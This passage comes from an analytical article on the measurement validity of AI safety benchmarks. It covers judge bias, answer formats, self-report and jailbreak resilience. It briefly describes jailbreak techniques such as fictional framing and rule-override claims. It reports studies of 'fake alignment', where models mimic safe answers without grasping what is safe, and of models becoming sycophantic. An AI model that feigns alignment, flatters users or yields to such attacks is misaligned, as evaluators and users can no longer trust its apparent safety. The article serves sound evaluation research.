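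Capability could explain the 0.52 correlation between TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer. In *Safetywashing*, TruthfulQA correlated with capability at 0.81. If that were also true in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, capability would account for the whole 0.52 as long as Do-Not-Answer correlated with it at 0.64 (0.52 / 0.81). They did not measure capability, so this remains open.

The 56-benchmark study supports the suspicion. Desai and colleagues classified TruthfulQA as a knowledge benchmark, as HELM does, and ran it as a multiple-choice test, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored free-form answers by their similarity to reference texts. The item-level comparison covered the six pairs formed by four knowledge benchmarks (TruthfulQA, MMLU, MedQA and OpenbookQA). Modeling separate abilities improved the AUC by only 0.002 on average. Even if the entire gain came from the three pairs that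 include TruthfulQA, those pairs would average only 0.004. In the multiple-choice format, a model's general knowledge therefore predicts its TruthfulQA answers almost as well as a separate TruthfulQA ability does.

Truthfulness could still exist as a trait. MASK, which compares a model's statements with its own beliefs, found that honesty did not rise with scale. But no factor analysis so far has combined MASK with another honesty test that separates lying from ignorance, which is the minimum needed to check whether such tests agree.

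### Toxicity and privacy

Toxicity is hard to study by correlation because current models rarely produce toxic text on the standard tests. Desai and colleagues stopped collecting results on RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of sentence openings that tend to elicit toxic continuations, when they saw that it was saturated. They also dropped BOLD, which measures bias in open-ended text, for the same reason. Their study therefore contains no correlation between two tests of toxic writing.

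It does contain Civil Comments, labelled as safety detection, which tests whether a model can classify online comments as toxic or not. Recognising toxic text and not producing it are different skills, and a model could have either without the other. Ai2's results also suggest that toxicity tests need their own evidence, because ToxiGen was only weakly related to the safety dimension that HarmBench defined.

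The 56-benchmark study has two privacy tests, which measure almost opposite things. ConfAIde compares a model's ratings of how sensitive information is with people's ratings. PersonalInfoLeak tests whether a model reveals real email addresses that it memorised in training. A larger model should understand privacy norms better but also have memorised more addresses. With only two tests, the average correlation within the privacy category is just the correlation between them, and a low value would not show which test caused it. Privacy scores fell strongly as capability rose, and memorisation is the obvious explanation for PersonalInfoLeak.

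*aiXamine* makes the strongest claim for privacy as a separate dimension. Its 2026 version covers more than 120 models and nine groups of tests, and describes privacy as nearly independent of the others. Its leading example is GPT-5, which has the highest overall score but lost 21.7 points on privacy compared with its predecessor, while gaining 3.8 points overall. If the overall score is a plain average of the nine groups, the other eight must have risen by about seven points each:

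(9 × 3.8 + 21.7) / 8 = 7.0

In most of the model families that the team compared, the newer generation was worse on privacy than the older one.

Independence from other dimensions satisfies the discriminant condition, but random noise would satisfy it too. For privacy to be a trait, its tests must also agree with one another. The scoring could make such agreement hard to see. Some of *aiXamine*'s tests count leaks, while its test of privacy awareness correlates the model's judgements with people's and rescales the result from −1…1 to 0…1, so a model whose judgements are unrelated to people's scores 0.5. An average of the two types of test could be nearly independent of everything else because its parts cancel out.

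### Training that moves the scores apart

Measuring every dimension before and after changing one model provides a different kind of evidence than correlations across finished models. If a general factor reflected something inside each model, one round of training should move the scores in the same direction.

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) ran such an experiment with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a model to give replies that people prefer. They used three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama 7B. They first trained each model to imitate about 100,000 preferred replies from a public Anthropic dataset (supervised fine-tuning), then trained it on comparisons between preferred and rejected replies, using either PPO or DPO. They took most of their tests from DecodingTrust.

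| Dimension | What the test counts | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Wrong actions that the model fails to call immoral | Fell from 56.8% to about 39% (better) |
| Toxicity | The worst of five completions for each prompt | Almost none |
| Stereotype bias | Agreement with stereotyped statements | Rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8 (worse) |
| Truthfulness | Correct answers on multiple-choice TruthfulQA | Fell by 25% (worse) |
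| Privacy | Revealing details that the user asked it to protect | Rose by 12% (worse) |

One dimension improved, toxicity stayed flat and three got worse. At face value, this rules out a single trait that general preference training strengthens. The team attributes the flat toxicity result to the data. A high toxicity score was found in 5.7% of the preferred replies, against 8.6% of the rejected ones, but the models still imitated the toxic text in the preferred replies during the first stage.

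The opposite results for ethics and bias may have a common cause, however. In the ethics test, the model must say whether each of 983 immoral actions is against human morality, so the good answer is always yes. In the bias test, it must say whether it agrees with each of 1,152 stereotyped statements, so the good answer is always no. A model that merely became more likely to say yes would improve on ethics and get worse on bias.

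The figures fit this reading. A program that said yes at random 40% of the time would have a bias score of 0.4 and would miss 60% of the wrong actions, which is close to where the models started. After training, they said yes to more than 80% of the stereotypes and to about 61% of the wrong actions. Li and colleagues suggest that training made the models more sycophantic, but they use this to explain only the bias result and treat the ethics result as real progress. To separate agreeableness from moral judgement, the ethics test would also need harmless actions, just as a refusal test needs harmless requests.

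The privacy result could also come from agreeableness, since the test directly asks a model to reveal what the user told it to keep private. But most of the change in bias and truthfulness came from the imitation stage, while most of the privacy leakage came from the comparison stage that followed, so two separate effects seem more likely than one. The experiment's other limits include its use of four small models and a single dataset not designed to improve privacy or truthfulness. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models but did not test any.

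*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports a narrower conflict, in which changes that made models more truthful also made them easier to jailbreak. The researchers traced this to particular attention heads (components that pass information between the words of a text) that carried signals for both refusal and hallucination. This matches the direction of the −0.56 correlation between TruthfulQA and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which makes that correlation less likely to be an accident of which models were in the sample.

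The conflict between truthfulness and refusal is avoidable. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into more interpretable parts, to find the directions behind refusal. When they kept further training from changing those directions, the models became more useful without becoming less safe. Truthfulness and refusal therefore overlap in the models studied but are not the same mechanism. A negative correlation between them may partly reflect how developers train models, and it could weaken if developers adopted methods like this one.

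One kind of training can also sharply lower a model's score on a single dimension. *aiXamine* describes models trained by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's outputs. On one base architecture, the score for robustness to altered inputs fell from 56.9 to 2.6, while the model kept much of its apparent capability. Robustness and capability usually rise together across models, as *Safetywashing* showed for static tests, but this case shows that training can lower one much more than the other.

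### Similar prompts and similar behaviour

Researchers can also sort safety benchmarks by what their prompts say, without running a single model on them. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, did this for five datasets: AEGIS 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, AILuminate and one from the company GretelAI. Their procedure has four steps:

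1. An embedding model converts each prompt to a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. An algorithm called UMAP compresses each list to two numbers, which gives a map.
3. K-means clustering divides the map into groups of nearby prompts.
4. GPT-4 reads a few prompts from each group and picks a name from an existing list of harms.

They settled on six groups, with names such as hate, self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning. To judge the result they used the silhouette score, which for one prompt is

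(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other prompts in its group and b its average distance to those in the nearest other group. The average was 0.47, so a typical prompt was roughly half as far from its own group as from the next one. This is a moderate separation, and it describes the two-dimensional map. UMAP can distort distances, which the team acknowledges. The number of groups is also somewhat arbitrary, as another common criterion suggested five.

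The datasets covered the six groups unevenly. GretelAI's prompts were mostly about privacy, and WildGuardMix had many about self-harm. The median prompt length in both was above 700 characters, compared with 55 to 136 in the other three, so part of the difference between datasets may come from how the teams wrote their prompts.

Bennion and colleagues use "orthogonality" to mean that two groups of prompts are about different things, whereas in factor analysis it means that knowing how models rank on one score doesn't help predict how they rank on another. Two groups of prompts can be orthogonal in either sense without being orthogonal in the other.

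Requests about cybercrime and requests about harassment differ in meaning, but a model that refuses one kind usually refuses the other. In Stewart and colleagues' audit of HarmBench, models' abilities on most harm domains often correlated at 0.65 to 0.85. Many of XSTest's unsafe prompts differ from a safe prompt by only a word or two, so an embedding model would probably group them together, but models that do well on the unsafe prompts tend to do worse on the safe ones. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of plainly harmful requests, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that they loaded on different factors.

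A map of prompts can reveal gaps in coverage, such as a suite having no questions about self-harm, but it can't show that the suite needs a separate self-harm score. Showing that would require enough models that handle self-harm well and other harms badly, or the reverse, to show up in the correlations.

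## How much of the agreement comes from judges and answer formats?

Two safety scores may correlate across models because both tests measure the same trait, or because the same judge or answer format produced both. Desai and colleagues found a strong effect of this second kind in bias benchmarks, where a gender score agreed better with the race score from its own benchmark than with another benchmark's gender score. Shared methods could inflate a general factor in the same way, or make a scoring rule look like a separate trait.

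### The multitrait-multimethod design

Campbell and Fiske's design measures every trait by every method, so that researchers can compare the correlations. Suppose that two judges each score two traits, say honesty and privacy, and write each standardised score as

score = 0.7 × trait + 0.5 × judge + error

The judge term is a consistent tendency to rate one model's replies higher or lower than they deserve, compared with other models' replies. The trait accounts for 0.7² = 49% of the variance, the judge for 25% and error for the remaining 26%. Let the two traits correlate at 0.3, and let the judges' tendencies be unrelated to the traits and to each other. The correlation between two scores is then the sum of what they share:

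| | Same judge | Unrelated judges |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests of the same trait | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Tests of different traits | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.15 |

The scores have convergent validity, because two judges' scores for the same trait correlate at 0.49. They barely have discriminant validity, because one judge's scores for different traits correlate at 0.40. If the judge loading were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the second correlation would be 0.51, and scores would correlate more when they shared a judge than when they shared a trait.

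A suite with a single judge gives researchers only the left-hand column. They see correlations of 0.40 and can't tell that the traits correlate at 0.3, or that the tests would correlate at only 0.15 without the shared judge. In a factor analysis of 37 scores, one shared judge would produce a first eigenvalue of 1 + 36 × 0.397 = 15.3, or 41% of the variance, compared with 6.3, or 17%, for 37 unrelated judges. Even if the 37 traits were uncorrelated, one judge with a loading of 0.5 would produce an eigenvalue of 10, well above the threshold of 5.34 from parallel analysis for Petrova and Burden's 24 models.

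Judges raise the correlations between benchmark scores only when they are stricter with some models than with others. A judge that takes half a point off every reply lowers all the averages but leaves the correlations unchanged.

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) also counts rewordings of the prompt, longer conversations and other languages as methods, and proposes treating the effect of each as a separate term in the score. The proposal is conceptual, but it makes clear that a judge is only one of several methods that a suite may hold constant without testing its effect.

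### How much do judges differ?

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured the effect of judges on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons. Three language models judged 141 replies, which four chatbots had given to 36 prompts. Messing also varied the wording of the judges' instructions and the temperature (a setting for randomness), and repeated each judgement. He then divided up the uncertainty in the average safety score:

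| Source of uncertainty | Share |
|---|---|
| Overall differences between judges | 43.8% |
| Differences between replies in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular replies | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% |

Temperature and repeated runs contributed almost nothing. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judgments.

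The largest share in this table is probably the least harmful for a factor analysis, because it mostly reflects how lenient each judge is overall. The 16.7% share is more worrying. If a judge's disagreements with the others tend to fall on the same chatbot's replies, they create a judge term that raises correlations. The study covers only four chatbots, which is too few to show whether this happens.

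*When No Benchmark Exists* reports a similar breakdown for SimpleAudit, a tool in which one model plays the user (the auditor), another answers (the target) and a third judges the conversation. Partial eta squared, the share of variance that a factor explains once the other factors' effects are set aside, was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. The researchers argue that most of the judge's effect is disagreement about absolute levels, which cancels when they compare two targets. The auditor's effect doesn't cancel, because changing the auditor changes which target looks safer and by how much. Petrova and Burden mostly avoid this problem because they write the user turns in advance, although in some scenarios a referee model decides whether the next turn runs.

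Small judges can also be more lenient. The smallest judge in the SimpleAudit study, with 4 billion parameters, gave a mild rating or a pass to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 rated as severe. Judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters did so in about 10% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 4% when it re-judged its own cases.

Reported agreement between judges can look better than it is. About 94% of Messing's AILuminate replies were safe. Two judges who each picked 94% of the replies at random and called them safe would agree on

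0.94² + 0.06² = 0.89

or 89% of them, without reading a word. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns about this and therefore also uses Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. In that study, individual judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but disagreed substantially with one another, and by different amounts for different criteria. Asking the same judge twice therefore reveals little about its bias. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), the variance between judges was about 13 times the variance between two runs of one judge.

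### One judge for 37 behaviours

Petrova and Burden's general factor is open to this objection because Claude Opus 4.5 scored all 37 behaviours. Their behaviours correlate at 0.54 on average. If the judge had a loading of 0.5 on every behaviour, removing it would leave 0.29, and the first eigenvalue would fall from 22.3 to

1 + 36 × 0.29 = 11.4

which is still more than twice the threshold. For the judge to produce the whole factor, its loading would have to be √0.54, or 0.73, so that more than half of the differences between models on every behaviour came from the judge's preferences. That seems unlikely, and Petrova and Burden have some evidence against it.

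When Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro judged about 450 conversations, Opus scored replies 0.63 points higher than GPT-5.2 on average, but the three judges broadly agreed on which replies were better. Each behaviour score draws on roughly 24 scenarios, which would average out some of the disagreement, so the judges probably agree more closely about whole models than about single conversations.

They also checked whether Opus favours models from its own developer, Anthropic. Opus rated Claude models 0.34 points above the others, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro gave them similar leads (0.39 and 0.35). After adjusting for how each judge uses the scale, the remaining bias was 0.01 points. But the three Claude models lead the other 21 by 0.93 points on the full benchmark, so the 450 conversations do not seem typical of it. The check also covers only one kind of favouritism, and would miss a preference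 for a certain style of reply that all three judges might share.

To check the judge, five human raters scored each of 50 conversations. The average human score correlated with the judge's at 0.84, and the two differed by 0.54 points on average on the five-point scale. This is good agreement on individual conversations, but 50 conversations are only about two per model. That is too few to show whether the judge consistently scores particular models too high, which is the error that would matter for the factor.

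People and the judge agreed much less about their reasons. Each scenario lists good behaviours and failures, and the raters and the judge marked the ones they had seen. Petrova and Burden measured the overlap with F1, which combines precision and recall. It was 0.69 for the good behaviours and 0.11 for the failures. If precision and recall were equal for the failures, only about one in nine of those the judge marked would also have been marked by most of the raters.

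This could be a sign of a halo effect, in which a rater forms a general impression and lets it influence the specific ratings. A halo would make the scores for all the behaviours correlate with each other. It would have to come from something visible in each conversation, such as tone, because the judge scores conversations one at a time. Petrova and Burden suggest less troubling explanations, including vague definitions of the failures and problems with the raters' interface. Any of these explanations could be right, and the high correlation doesn't distinguish between them.

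The multitrait-multimethod design could directly test how much of the agreement comes from the judge. A second judge could score all 21,048 conversations (24 models on 877 scenarios), and researchers could correlate each behaviour's scores from one judge with every other behaviour's scores from the other. If those correlations averaged close to 0.54, the judge would account for little of the agreement. Petrova and Burden report no factor analysis of another judge's scores.

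### String matching and the contextual harm factor

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't use one judge for all eight scores, but benchmarks scored in the same way could still form a factor of their own. Their published tables show such a pattern. The contextual harm factor consists of the two benchmarks that rely on string matching (AdvBench and Health-ORSC), and all four benchmarks in the refusal factor use a language model as judge. Only the truthfulness factor combines two kinds of scoring.

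The factors thus largely line up with the scoring methods. If eight benchmarks were sorted at random into groups of four, two and two, the two string-matched ones would form a pair one time in 14, so chance could explain the grouping, as could the benchmarks' content. The scoring rule could also produce it. String matching usually looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so it misses refusals worded differently and counts responses that apologise and then comply as refusals. A model's habits of phrasing would therefore push its scores on both benchmarks in the same direction, regardless of whether it complies with harmful requests.

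Two studies found that counting refusal phrases can give very misleading results. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) counted such phrases in 2,500 replies to everyday prompts. Human readers tended to rate models that used more of them as less guarded (a correlation of −0.42), so Contreras discarded the measure. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that replacing a language-model judge with a keyword classifier for refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Neither study examined AdvBench or Health-ORSC, where the prompts call for refusals more often and counting phrases may work better.

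Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't discuss the overlap between factors and scoring methods, though they do consider judges elsewhere. For example, they suggest that lenient judging may explain why only HarmBench fits slightly better with a minimum chance of passing. The overlap doesn't prove that contextual harm is an artefact of scoring. An easy test would be to score the existing replies to AdvBench and Health-ORSC with a language-model judge. If the two benchmarks then joined the refusal factor, the scoring rule probably caused the separation.

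### Scoring noise

Random scoring errors weaken correlations, whereas a shared judge strengthens them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured these errors by repeatedly sending the same prompts to the same endpoint (a provider's online service for accessing a model) and scoring the replies the same way each time. The typical endpoint's result changed on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items and 25% of TruthfulQA items.

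These errors come partly from the models and providers, since replies can vary even at the lowest temperature setting. But TruthfulQA's scoring probably makes them worse, because it applies a cut-off to the similarity score, so a small change of wording can turn a pass into a failure.

A disagreement rate of 25% matters little for a whole benchmark. If each result has an independent chance p of being wrong, two runs disagree on 2p(1 − p) of the items, which gives p = 0.15. Over 817 items, the random error in the total score is then

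√(0.15 × 0.85 / 817) = 0.012

or about 1.2 percentage points, small compared with the usual differences between models. For single items the effect is much larger. On an item that half of the models pass, a disagreement rate of 25% means that two runs correlate at only 0.5, compared with 0.94 for a rate of 2.8%. Noise alone would therefore halve the correlation between two such TruthfulQA items. This may be one reason why even three dimensions left so much unexplained in the item-level analysis.

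A model's behaviour can change between runs even when its name stays the same. One endpoint's TruthfulQA results differed on 33.6% of items from its results two months earlier, compared with the 2.0% expected from ordinary variation.

### Multiple choice and free response

Answer format is another method that a suite can share across traits. In *Fake Alignment*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023) wrote safety questions on fairness, individual harm, legality, privacy and civic virtue, and put each to 14 models in two forms. In the open-ended form, the model answered freely and GPT-4 judged whether the answer was safe. In the multiple-choice form, the model had to pick the safe answer, and passed only if it still picked it when the options changed places.

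The models averaged 95% on the open-ended questions and 51% on the multiple-choice ones. To check whether multiple choice was too hard for them, the team also gave them 100 school science questions in both forms, and the gap was only about five points. The team concluded that the models had memorised a safe style of answering without learning what is safe, and called this fake alignment. When the team trained two of the models on the safe answers, both then scored 100% on the open-ended questions, but one model's multiple-choice score rose only from 17% to 29% and the other's fell from 11% to 7%.

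With two traits and two formats, the study is a small multitrait-multimethod design. The published scores give these correlations across the 14 models:

| | Safety, multiple choice | Safety, open-ended | Science, multiple choice | Science, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, multiple choice | 1 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Safety, open-ended | 0.46 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Science, multiple choice | 0.92 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.57 |
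| Science, open-ended | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 1 |

The multiple-choice safety test clearly fails the discriminant condition. It correlates at 0.92 with multiple-choice science and 0.64 with open-ended science, but at only 0.46 with open-ended safety. In this sample, it mostly measured ability, particularly the ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

The sample has only 14 models, all from 2023, and many are related. Their sizes vary widely, which strengthens any correlation with ability. Every model scored above 85% on the open-ended safety test, and this near-saturation lowers its correlations with everything else. The 95% intervals are 0.75 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.92 and −0.09 to 0.80 for the correlation of 0.46.

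Newer models show smaller gaps. Gringras compared the two formats on 220 matched items from five benchmarks, using five models available in February 2026:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Factual recall | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The fifth benchmark, on sycophancy, had the largest gap, with open-ended scores 19.6 points higher. Safety scores were higher in the open-ended format, while knowledge scores stayed level or fell. Gringras warns that the scoring method also differs between formats, because a program extracts the multiple-choice answers and a language model judges the open-ended ones. The gaps therefore cannot be attributed to the format alone.

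As with judges, a gap that is equal for all models would not affect a factor analysis. The gaps in sycophancy were far from equal:

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |

The best model changes with the format, and so does the order of DeepSeek and Mistral. The two rankings still correlate at 0.80, though five models are too few to measure the agreement precisely. On BBQ, the best and worst models in the open-ended format are only 2.5 points apart, or three replies out of 120, so the scores are too close to saturation and could hardly correlate with any other measure.

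*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on 150 news questions, with and without answer options. Average accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to between 70% and 71% without them, but the researchers found that the chatbots ranked in the same order. News questions test knowledge and retrieval, and rankings on these may change less with format than rankings on sycophancy do.

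Answer format could also affect which benchmarks align with safety and which with capability. In Ai2's analysis, the benchmarks that aligned with reasoning included BBQ, WMDP and GPQA, which are all multiple-choice, while those that aligned most with safety used open-ended replies. Much of this division must come from content, since WMDP and GPQA test knowledge, but BBQ might align differently if it were scored on open-ended replies.

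### Self-report and behaviour

The easiest way to measure a trait is to ask the model about itself. Contreras tested whether the answers predict behaviour. He wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits typical of language models, such as needless refusals and disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. A factor analysis of the 240 direct items produced five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. These factors were excellent by the usual internal standards, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93 and nearly identical factors in the two halves of the data.

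Contreras then collected the 2,500 replies to everyday prompts. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300 on the same five traits, and three language models rated all 2,500.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
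| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and model judges agreed moderately about how the models behave, while the models' descriptions of themselves were nearly unrelated to either. Guardedness is the most relevant of these traits for safety. The human ratings of it were the most reliable of the five, yet Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average and people rated it slightly above average. Measurement error doesn't explain the result. Dividing the −0.14 by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities gives

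−0.14 / √(0.94 × 0.62) = −0.18

which is still no sign of agreement.

In the responsiveness row, self-report tracked the language-model judges' ratings (0.53) much better than the human ratings (0.18), and adjusting for length and formatting did not remove the link. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.04, uncorrected for multiple tests), and Contreras treats it as suggestive. Judges and models may share an idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like that differs somewhat from people's. If the effect is real, adding more language-model judges to a panel would not remove it. Judges can also rely on surface features more than people do. Their verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings.

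The form of the question mattered even within self-report. Contreras also wrote items that describe a scenario and offer four responses. Direct questions and scenario items about the same habits ranked the models in unrelated orders, with a mean correlation of −0.07.

Safety suites contain self-report items too, sometimes alongside tests of behaviour. Petrova and Burden's published example for self-preservation is a question about whether the model would want its developers to remove a kill switch, while their other published examples put the model in a situation and score what it does. If most of the self-preservation scenarios are self-report questions, the difference in method could explain their near-zero loading on the general factor just as well as a separate trait could.

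*SameFact* (2026) is designed to isolate such effects. It gives a model the same task, facts and proposed action in three ways. The model either states whether the action is safe, decides whether to let it go ahead, or chooses its own next action from several. For the stated verdict, the score is

P(block | unsafe facts) − P(block | safe facts)

and the other two scores compare safe and unsafe facts in the same way. A model that blocks everything gets zero, so a general tendency to refuse can't pass for good judgement. The study's subtitle reports that the same safety facts lead to different responses across these interfaces.

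## Are ordinary behaviour and behaviour under attack the same trait?

A suite can also present the same harmful request both in ordinary words and inside a jailbreak, which may add a fictional setting, disguise the wording or claim to override the model's rules. If one trait governs how models respond to both versions, a single score can cover them. If there are two traits, a model that looks safe in ordinary use may be among the easiest to jailbreak.

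### What one trait would predict

Item response theory makes the one-trait prediction precise. An attack makes a request harder to refuse, so it raises the difficulty b, while the model's tendency to refuse, θ, stays the same. Every score falls and the models keep their order. For example, suppose that a = 1, the plain requests have b = 0 and the attack raises b to 2:

| θ | Safe replies, plain | Safe replies, under attack | Drop in points |
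|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 10 |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 38 |
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 38 |
| −2 | 12% | 2% | 10 |

The drops are very unequal even though these models differ in only one trait. Unequal drops are therefore weak evidence for a second trait, and the order of the models is more informative. Here are five invented models with two possible sets of results under attack:

| Model | Plain | Under attack, one trait | Under attack, two traits |
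|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 78% | 60% |
| B | 92% | 72% | 78% |
| C | 88% | 66% | 54% |
| D | 84% | 60% | 72% |
| E | 80% | 54% | 66% |
| Mean | 88% | 66% | 66% |

The mean falls by 22 points in both cases. With one trait, the rank correlation between plain and attack scores is 1. With two, the differences in rank are 3, 1, 2, 2 and 2, so

ρ = 1 − 6 × (9 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 4) / (5 × 24) = −0.10

Even if ordinary behaviour and behaviour under attack were the same trait, the two scores would not correlate perfectly, because both contain random error. If 90% of the variance in the plain scores and 80% of the variance in the attack scores comes from that trait, the expected correlation is √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.85.

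Rankings also move when only the judge changes. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models with 12 versions of the judge's instructions, using the same replies each time. The average Kendall's τ (the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) was 0.89, so about one pair in 18 swapped places. Most swaps involved models in the middle of the ranking. Researchers therefore need to know how consistent the rankings are within each condition, ordinary or under attack, before they can interpret the agreement between the two.

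### From HarmBench to paired tests

Early jailbreak benchmarks mainly compared attacks. HarmBench (2024) counted each reply as a success or a failure and gave each attack a success rate. StrongREJECT (2024) argued that such counts can exaggerate success, because a reply that isn't a refusal may still contain little useful harmful information. It also scores how specific and convincing each reply is.

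Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, review these methods and point out a problem with the comparison to plain requests. Where earlier jailbreak benchmarks included a plain condition, they scored it with their own definition of harm, so the results were not comparable with those of a standalone safety benchmark. MLCommons instead uses AILuminate's prompts and hazard categories for both conditions. It defines the resilience gap as

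resilience gap = safe rate on plain requests − safe rate under attack

### Thirty-nine models in 2025

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, used the first version, v0.5, to test 39 open-weight text models on 1,200 plain prompts and then on attack versions of the same prompts. Every model scored lower on the attack versions, and the average safe rate fell from 79.89% to 60.07%. The models were also graded in five bands, from Poor to Excellent. Under attack, four kept their grade, 29 dropped one grade and six dropped two.

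A single trait could produce nearly the same pattern of uneven falls, so they may not mean that some models have a separate weakness to attack. In the item response model, if every prompt has the same discrimination, an attack that raises all difficulties equally divides every model's odds of a safe reply by the same number. The average odds fell from 3.97 to 1.50, a factor of 2.6. According to MLCommons' results page *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a Good grade covers unsafe rates from 7.7% to 23.1%, and Poor begins at 46.3%.

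If a model gave 8% unsafe replies and its odds of a safe reply fell 2.6-fold, its unsafe rate would rise to 19% and it would still be Good. A model at the bottom of the Good band would become Poor after only a 2.9-fold fall. Five of the six models that dropped two grades went from Good to Poor, so they need not have been unusually vulnerable. The sixth went from Very Good to Fair, which requires at least a 3.6-fold fall. The grade counts are therefore compatible with one trait, though they don't establish that the models kept their order.

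Goel and colleagues treat safety and jailbreak resistance as independent characteristics. They suggest measuring the independence by counting the replies that change from safe to unsafe, and from unsafe to safe, when an attack is added. But random scoring errors also produce changes in both directions. If a judge wrongly flagged 10% of safe replies at random, 9% of them would appear to change each way even if the attack did nothing. The count also compares prompts within one model, while whether the traits are separate depends on comparisons between models. A model could fail on different prompts in the two conditions and still rank the same in both.

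### Eight models in 2026

Version 1.0 covers fewer models, but its procedure is better documented. Maple and colleagues chose popular open-weight models, with at most one per developer in each of two size classes, which limits the problem of related models. Eight completed the test, three with up to 31 billion parameters and five larger. Each received 264 plain prompts (24 for each of 11 hazards) and attack versions of those prompts. The published results cover 11 attacks.

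The average unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. If all eight count equally, the five larger ones must have averaged

(8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) / 5 = −0.5

or almost no change. Three of them (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to plain requests. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points.

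If an attack only made requests harder to refuse, it should make a model safer only by chance. Chance could explain small changes, since a model's plain unsafe rate has a standard error of about two points on 264 prompts. Maple and colleagues suggest other explanations: the model may recognise the attack from how the prompt looks and refuse whatever it asks for, it may misunderstand a disguised request and give a harmless answer, or the judge may misunderstand a disguised reply. Only some of these would be evidence of a separate ability to resist attacks. A model that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak would also refuse harmless requests in the same form, but the benchmark has no such requests to test this.

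The judges' accuracy is also hard to assess. On replies labelled by people, they missed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Judges with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any set of replies, but they flagged only 18.65% under attack, so their error rates on the benchmark must be different. Nobody knows whether those rates are the same for every model. The gap for Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the smaller models, may also be inflated, because Maple and colleagues used it to generate the prompts for one attack and to choose attack settings.

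Maple and colleagues describe baseline safety and jailbreak robustness as "related but separate system properties", but they do not report a rank correlation between the two. The smaller models could have been the least safe in both conditions, with attacks widening the differences between models but barely changing their ranking. Eight models are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If it were 0.8, its 95% interval would run from 0.22 to 0.96, compared with 0.65 to 0.89 for 39 independent models.

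The direct evidence is therefore very limited. The larger comparison is consistent with a single trait, but also with other explanations, and the smaller one contains three unexplained improvements under attack. *Safetywashing* and the audit of agent-safety benchmarks both included jailbreaks, but neither compared results on the same requests with and without an attack.

### Low robustness scores in a one-factor suite

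Petrova and Burden's analysis found only one factor, even though Robustness, which covers attacks and conflicting instructions, was the lowest-scoring of their six categories for 14 of 24 models, including the top three. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best model overall, scored 4.03 on Robustness and 4.88 on Safety.

These two findings are compatible, because factor analysis uses only the correlations between scores, which do not depend on the averages. A low average means the tests are hard, the models are weak at them, or both.

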